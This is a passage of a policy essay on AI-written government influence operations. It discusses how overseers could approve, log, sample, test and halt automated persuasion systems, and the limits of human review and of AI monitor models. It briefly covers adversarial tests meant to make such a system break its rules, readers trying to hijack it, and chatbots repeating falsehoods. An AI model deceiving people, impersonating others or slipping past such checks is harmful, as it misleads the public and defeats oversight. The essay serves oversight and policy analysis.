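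Neither operation depended on huge volume. A few competent writers could have produced 100 articles, and AI's main contribution to the Iranian columns was probably fluent English. They reached readers because real editors trusted a byline. But a well-made front does not guarantee readers. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a Russia-linked research institute that was built with ChatGPT and listed real experts without their consent, yet its posts reached few people.

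OpenAI has rated the impact of such operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised before he joined the company. The scale runs from 1, for messages that stay within one community on one platform, to 6, for a campaign that provokes a change in policy or a call for violence. In May 2024 OpenAI rated five operations, including STOIC, at 2 or lower. The scale is useful because it ignores how much an operation posts, so a single column in a real newspaper can count for more than thousands of unread posts. But it measures how far a message spreads and what it provokes, and a message can spread widely without convincing anybody.

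AI chatbots can also extend a claim's reach by repeating it. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Readers who would ignore an anonymous account may well trust a chatbot's answer to their own question, and the operator pays nothing to reach them.

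### Who can see these operations

Each company sees only the part of an operation that touches its own product. *Anthropic Disrupts Iran's Use Of Claude To Spread Propaganda, Spy On Dissidents* (Bezhan) reports that Anthropic caught Iranian users who were spreading state propaganda and spying on dissidents. Anthropic could catch them because they used its model, Claude. No AI company could read the instructions that the agent networks gave to downloaded Chinese models.

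Newspapers depend on what officials and researchers choose to share. American officials have good reason to talk about Chinese and Iranian networks and none to mention their own. The cases in company reports and the press are therefore a poor sample of what democratic governments do.

There are also fewer independent observers now. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) used X's removal of a Chinese bot network to argue that the United States had dismantled much of its own capacity to study foreign influence campaigns, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center. Fewer researchers will find fewer operations, so the number of operations could appear to fall even if it has not.

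### "Stupider" campaigns

DiResta (2026) argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can improve both the quantity and the quality of foreign propaganda campaigns, but that it is still uncertain whether the campaigns influence public opinion. Some of the gains are in office work that no persuasion experiment measures. For example, propagandists in Iran planned the funeral of the Supreme Leader with help from Claude, and also used it to write doctrine for influence campaigns. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in Drozdiak (2026), *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, worries that AI helps foreign governments plan operations and choose audiences.

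Emerson Brooking, the former Pentagon adviser, is more dismissive, and told The Intercept in 2025 that AI tends to make such campaigns "stupider". The slop Graphika found and IntelEye's failed accounts support his view. So does the weak response to the US military's fake accounts in 2022, which shows that operators could waste effort at scale without AI agents. The DCWeekly study is evidence against his view, because the site's articles remained as persuasive after it began using AI. Brooking is probably right about operators who use AI to avoid thinking about their audience. DiResta's position is a safer basis for policy because it allows for operators who use the technology well.

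A crude campaign can still embarrass a government, as the Pentagon's vaccine messages did. If AI makes such campaigns cheaper, officials will be tempted to approve more of them, and each one could be exposed.

### What the size of the effect means for oversight

If the effects are large, hidden conversations with individuals need the strictest control. Laboratory results suggest that a system could move someone's opinion by ten points in less than ten minutes. In that case, people outside the operating department should approve such conversations in advance and see tests of the system's accuracy as well as its persuasiveness. The effects fade, but that is little reassurance before an election, because a campaign in the last few days needs them to last only until the vote.

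If the effects are small and reaching people is expensive, overseers should track what governments spend to reach them. Advertisements, bought accounts and paid influencers all leave invoices, which an auditor can check without judging the messages. Small effects also weaken the argument for secrecy. An official who wants to hide the government's role should have to show that the audience is reachable and that an open message would do worse, since getting caught is no less damaging when the audience is small. Some small effects would still matter, such as in a close election or where a few frightened people refuse a vaccine.

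The evidence so far supports the second possibility for anonymous posts and the first for long conversations that people choose to have. Citizens already go to official websites for help with taxes or benefits, so a government chatbot there would not need to attract an audience. Instructing it to argue for the minister's policy therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as running a network of fake accounts abroad.

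In either case, the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on its influence plans should list output, reach and change in belief separately. Measuring change in belief would require a comparison group, such as similar towns where the advertisements did not run. A contractor can easily produce a million posts, and a committee that sees only the output figure might mistake it for success.

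## Can overseers inspect an operation that writes its own messages?

An inspector could ask to see a leaflet that a commander had approved, but when software writes a different reply to every reader, there is no single text to inspect. Officials approve a model, a set of instructions and some limits. Two people in the same town may receive contradictory messages, and a contractor may hold the only records. The software may also behave differently after its supplier updates the model, even if nobody in the command has changed anything.

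Suppose a contractor runs a system that sends 50,000 messages a day for a US military command, replying to social media posts about Chinese-financed ports in three countries. Its written rules forbid it to state falsehoods, impersonate real people, make medical claims or address Americans. The command must notify the defence committees within 48 hours of starting, so the system could send 100,000 messages before the notice is due.

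### Changes that require fresh approval

For an automated system, the undefined "change in scope" in the 48-hour rule should give way to a specific list. The command would need fresh approval before it:

- switched to another model or a new version of the same one
- rewrote the standing instructions that the model receives with every task
- gave the system a new power, such as replying to people when it had only drafted posts
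- added a language, platform, country or type of reader
- raised the number of messages above an agreed daily limit

Software can enforce much of this list. Engineers can calculate a hash, a short code derived from a file, for the approved instructions and settings. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so the system could recalculate the hash whenever it started and refuse to run if it didn't match the approved one. Years later, an inspector could use the same hashes to confirm that the command ran the instructions and settings the commander signed.

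This check is weaker when the model runs on somebody else's computers. OpenAI explains in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it hosts its models for the Pentagon in the cloud and runs and updates its own classifiers, which are automatic filters that look for forbidden uses. The updates are probably desirable, but they could change what the system writes without changing the command's own files. The command should therefore require its supplier to announce changes in advance and keep the approved version available until somebody has tested the new one.

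The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 encourages haste by requiring officials to make suppliers' latest models available within 30 days of public release. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) calls this demand "striking". A command could make the latest model available and still use an older, approved one for influence work, but busy staff will be tempted to treat an update as routine maintenance.

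A system that learns from the responses it gets could drift from writing about ports to writing about vaccines without any change to its model, instructions or other settings. The list therefore needs at least one trigger based on output. For example, the system could pause for human review if more than 1 percent of a day's messages (500 in the invented case) concerned subjects outside the plan.

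### Tests against written prohibitions

Testers can check whether software makes medical claims, but not whether it is "responsible". For each written prohibition, they would prepare several hundred conversations designed to make the system break it. One simulated reader might ask whether a Chinese vaccine contains pork, and another might mention halfway through that she is a student in Ohio. The testers should not work for the contractor, and the approving official should see the failure rates before signing. The testers should also measure accuracy under the exact instructions the command plans to use, because in the British experiments on persuasion, the most persuasive settings also produced more false claims.

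Even a system with a perfect test score could break its rules many times a day. If 3,000 trial messages contained no violations, the testers could be about 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 0.1 percent. At a rate just under that, the hypothetical system would still break its rules almost 50 times a day. Real readers will also try things no tester imagined, and some will try to hijack the system.

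Congress has created part of the framework for such tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a new Pentagon team that must write standards for the performance, testing and security of AI models, and for compliance with the department's ethical principles. Intelligence agencies must adopt testing standards that cover "lawfulness" and "trustworthiness". The summary mentions no specific test for persuasion, so someone would have to add one.

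It is less certain that officials will take testing seriously. *Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026), a legal commentary, argues that the January strategy treats testing and security authorisation as obstacles, which a new Barrier Removal Board can waive. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's weapons-testing office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, though its staffing later partly recovered. That office would not normally test a chatbot, so the cut is better evidence of the department's priorities than of its capacity to check persuasion software.

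### Logs, and who holds them

Every later check depends on a complete log. For each message, it should record:

- the text, the time, the account that posted it and the post it answered
- the exact model version, instructions and settings
- the intended audience, and the data the system used to choose it
- any draft that a filter blocked, and any change that a person made

The log would be easy to store. Even at 20 kilobytes a message, the invented system would produce about one gigabyte a day, which fits on a memory stick. It is harder to ensure that the log is complete and that the right people can open it. Each entry could include a hash of the previous one, so that deleting an entry would break the chain. The system could also send a copy straight to a computer outside the contractor's control, ideally one belonging to an inspector whose remit covers the operation.

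Ordinary records rules give agencies too much discretion over what to keep. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) explains that the National Archives tells agencies to keep a record of their AI use when they rely on it for decisions or official business. An influence campaign is plainly official business. But agencies judge for themselves when their AI use is important enough to count as a record, so an agency might save the messages and discard the instructions that produced them.

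Some legislators have begun to ask about such records. In October 2026 Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to the White House requesting a closed-door briefing on how it keeps AI inputs and outputs, its contracts with suppliers, and any past incidents. Press reports that President Trump had spent hours talking to the chatbot Grok prompted the letter. It was not about influence operations, but an inspector could put almost the same questions to a military command. As members of the minority party, Raskin and Garcia could not compel the White House to answer.

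The 2026 defence act makes it easier to find out which companies are involved. *Vendor support to clandestine activities*, in the U.S. Code, requires the defence secretary to keep a central system with information on every commercial vendor, including subcontractors, that supports past, current or planned clandestine activity. Clandestine activity includes anything in which the government intends to hide its role, so the system covers fake news sites as well as secret raids. The department must use the system whenever it expects a vendor to support such work. An official worried about the contractor behind the vaccine messages could use a system like this to find the contractor's other hidden programmes.

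However, Congress designed the database mainly to stop secret operations from interfering with each other and to reduce the risk from foreign spies. The law limits it to the minimum information needed for those purposes, so an inspector should expect to find company names but not messages. The secretary can also leave a vendor out for security reasons. The defence and intelligence committees must then be told within seven days how many vendors were left out and why, and what kinds of work they do. An earlier version from the House Armed Services Committee would have required a report and a briefing on the plan for the database, but the codified section requires only the notices about omissions.

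### How large a sample would inspectors need?

With a complete log, inspectors could draw messages at random. If a share *p* of all messages breaks the rules, *n* separately drawn messages will contain no violations with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If the violation rate *p* is 0.1 percent, the first 100,000 messages in the invented operation contain 100 violations. Multiplying 0.999 by itself 3,000 times gives about 0.05, so a sample of 3,000 messages has a 95 percent chance of including at least one violation. For other rates, the sample size needed for the same chance is about 3 divided by *p*.

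| Share of messages that break the rules | Violations among 100,000 messages | Random sample for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1,000 | About 300 |
| 0.1 percent | 100 | About 3,000 |
| 0.01 percent | 10 | About 30,000 |

(The last figure is a little too high, because a sample that large is a sizeable part of the whole log.)

On average, the sample of 3,000 would contain three of the 100 violations, and the other 97 would already be online. Sampling can show overseers that a system is breaking its rules, and roughly how often, but it doesn't protect the people who read the first messages.

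The calculation assumes that inspectors draw each message separately from the whole log. They would often want to read whole conversations instead, because a reply may make little sense alone. Suppose they read 100 conversations of 30 messages each, and all the violations are in one conversation in a thousand. They would still read 3,000 messages, but their chance of finding a violation would fall from 95 percent to about 10 percent, because they would have made only 100 separate draws. Violations can also cluster in time, so inspectors who sample only Monday's messages would miss a fault that began with an update on Tuesday.

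If reviewers recognise only half of the violations they see, they need about 6,000 messages to have the same chance of finding one. A rule that merely forbids "manipulation" is so vague that two careful reviewers may disagree about many messages, leaving *p* without a clear value. Reviewers also cannot detect some deceptions from any single message. If 500 invented residents each complain about a port, every sentence may be true, but readers will get a false idea of how many local people oppose it. Inspectors would discover this only by examining the accounts that sent the messages.

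Sampling the log cannot correct for messages missing from it. The contractor's software might fail to record messages on one platform, or a paid influencer might rewrite a message before posting it. Inspectors should compare the log with an independent count, such as the platform's count of posts from the accounts, or with the AI supplier's bill, since suppliers commonly charge by the amount of text.

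Targeted sampling can find concentrated faults much faster. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 messages mention vaccines and half of those break the rules. An inspector who searched for the word and read five of the 200 at random would have a 97 percent chance of finding a violation. Other good targets are messages sent just after an update, arguments with hostile readers, posts with unusually many views, and anything that drew a complaint. Inspectors would still need a random sample, because they can only target problems they have thought of.

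Another AI model could read every message and flag suspicious ones. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI suggests "AI-enabled oversight tools" for some high-risk government uses. This is probably the only affordable way to check all 50,000 messages a day. But the second model may share the first one's blind spots, especially if the same company made both, so people should also check a sample of the messages it passes. GAO (2026) similarly keeps people in charge of critical decisions in the strategy for its own use of AI, and warns that AI cannot replace the first-hand evidence that auditors get from site visits and from the people affected. An inspector of influence work would also learn things from the operators that the log did not record.

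### Suspension, later review and publication

Someone must be able to act on what inspectors find in a sample. In the campaign against Chinese vaccines, some deceptive messages continued for months after the National Security Council ordered the military to stop. An automated system should be easier to halt, because one official could withdraw its access to the accounts. A command could program it to pause at once if it impersonated a real person, made a medical claim or stopped recording its messages. An official outside the command would then decide whether it could restart.

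Pausing an operation can do harm. A network of accounts that goes silent mid-conversation may expose itself, and a system that sends accurate flood warnings should not shut down over one misspelled name. Officials should therefore agree before launch which errors require a pause and which only need correcting.

After the operation, reviewers can run the same system again with the same instructions and see how often it repeats a mistake, which was never possible with human writers. This works only if somebody has kept the model. A supplier may retire an old version within a few years, so the contract should require the supplier to preserve it for a fixed period. Reviewers should also compare the command's forecasts of accuracy, cost and domestic exposure with the results, and check that staff sought fresh approval whenever the list required it.

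When approving the operation, the commander could set a publication date, perhaps three years after the operation ends, and would need an inspector's agreement to postpone that date. The standing instructions would often be the most useful thing to publish, because readers may learn more about what officials intended from two pages of instructions than from a million messages. Before publication, officials should remove the names of people who replied and protect local partners who could face reprisals. A published list of accounts and sites would also help AI companies keep the material out of future training data.

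### How many messages can one person judge?

A "human in the loop" usually means a person who must approve each action before a system takes it. The table is based on the assumption that a reviewer can concentrate on messages for six hours a day.

| Time spent on each message | What a reviewer could check | Messages per reviewer per day | Reviewers needed for 50,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Language and obvious banned topics | 2,160 | 24 |
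| 30 seconds | A short reply, without its context | 720 | 70 |
| 2 minutes | The reply, the post it answers and the written rules | 180 | 278 |
| 10 minutes | Whether a factual claim is true | 36 | 1,389 |

In the experiment with elite debaters, the AI's replies averaged 294 words, which take more than a minute just to read. Two minutes per message is therefore a modest allowance for review, and at that rate one campaign would need 278 reviewers. A command with that many suitable people would have much less need for the software. Nine reviewers could read a sample of 3,000 messages in two days.

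More staff would not entirely solve the problem. If one message in a thousand breaks the rules, a reviewer who reads 180 a day will see a violation about once every six working days, and it is hard to stay alert for something so rare. OpenAI's principles acknowledge that reviewers may defer to a system or "lack the bandwidth" to assess what it produces. For the use of force, the principles require people to make informed decisions about the type of target, the duration, the area and other limits, but not about every action. Colonel Wilcox wants a similar approach for influence work. It is reasonable for short factual replies, provided that people also read samples and handle sensitive cases themselves.

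OpenAI is stricter about election campaigns and does not accept human review as a sufficient safeguard for tailored messages. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbids customers from producing individualised or segmented campaign messages "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". The rule covers candidates, parties and ballot measures, so it would not apply to a campaign about foreign ports.

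A very small office supports the Responsible AI framework that SOCOM's spokesman cited as a guarantee of human oversight. In October 2026 GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reported that the office faced "collaboration and workforce challenges". By February the office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, as Oliverio (2026) also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The department's council for coordinating Responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

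GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI system each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three did not know. Four said no requirement for their system matched the department's Responsible AI principles. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) notes that SOCOM was one of the ten, but the public summaries do not identify SOCOM's answers or mention an influence system.

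GAO warned that ten cases cannot represent the department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February. The three-person office also writes guidance and tools, and leaves most monitoring to the commands. If those three people did nothing but read messages at two minutes each, a sample of 3,000 would take each of them about 33 hours. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. Until it does, its promise of human oversight depends mostly on what each command chooses to do.

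### Can AI suppliers act as a check?

AI companies already investigate other people's influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted more than 40 networks, including some for scams and hacking as well as propaganda, that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". An American campaign run through invented local people would fit this definition.

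The published rules for ordinary customers would forbid such a campaign. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans fake personas, fake news outlets and hidden sponsorship of messages meant to influence public opinion. It also bans planting misleading sources for search engines and AI systems to find, which would rule out some ways of producing the citable material SOCOM wanted. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit deceiving or manipulating people and interfering in foreign or domestic elections. Customers need OpenAI's approval for any national security use.

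Anthropic and OpenAI can both make exceptions for governments. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the safeguards adequate. In its first exceptions, described in *Expanding access to Claude for government* (2024), Anthropic allowed selected agencies to use its model to identify covert influence campaigns but kept its ban on disinformation campaigns. OpenAI can approve exceptions case by case, and its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* confirms that express permissions in existing agreements still apply.

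OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon permits "all lawful purposes", subject to limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Neither these limits nor the list of uses ruled out by OpenAI's national security principles mentions influence work. Under section 1631, clandestine military influence is lawful if the president or defence secretary authorises it. The agreement may therefore permit it, although the published extracts do not settle whether OpenAI's general ban on deception also applies. OpenAI's principle of refusing to support uses that evade required oversight could still help overseers. A command that hid an operation from the defence committees would breach this principle, but OpenAI would probably never know whether the committees had been notified.

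The Pentagon is also pressing suppliers to drop their own limits. Defense One (2026) reported that the January strategy ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts within 180 days. In February Anthropic refused to drop its two remaining bans, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth then declared Anthropic's model a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label*, 2026). A divided appeals court upheld the decision in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

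Neither of those bans concerned persuasion, but the dispute showed other suppliers how a refusal could hurt them. The department can also turn to competitors. It announced agreements with eight leading AI companies in May, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

Even a supplier more willing to challenge a government would be poorly suited to overseeing it. OpenAI argues that democratic institutions, and not "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI. This position suits a company that sells to the Pentagon, but it is also sound, since voters cannot remove a company's policy team. Suppliers are better suited to providing evidence than to deciding what governments may do. They can keep their own usage records, announce model changes and give inspectors an independent count of the text a system has produced.

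None of this is available when an operator uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The company that made it cannot see the messages, update its filters or cut off access. OpenAI says it can verify that the Pentagon respects its limits because it hosts its models in the cloud, but the maker of a downloaded model has no such check. The vendor database might not help either, because a free download need not involve a contract with the model's maker. The operator would not have to give up much persuasive power, as the British experiments with a small Llama model showed. The 2026 defence act bars the Pentagon from using DeepSeek and other AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with some waivers, but American open models remain available.

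Open-weight models have one advantage for inspectors. A downloaded model doesn't change until its operator changes it, and an inspector can copy the exact version and run it again years later. But with a downloaded model, the operator or its contractor would hold the only log, so Congress should require a copy of the log outside their control before such a system sends its first message.
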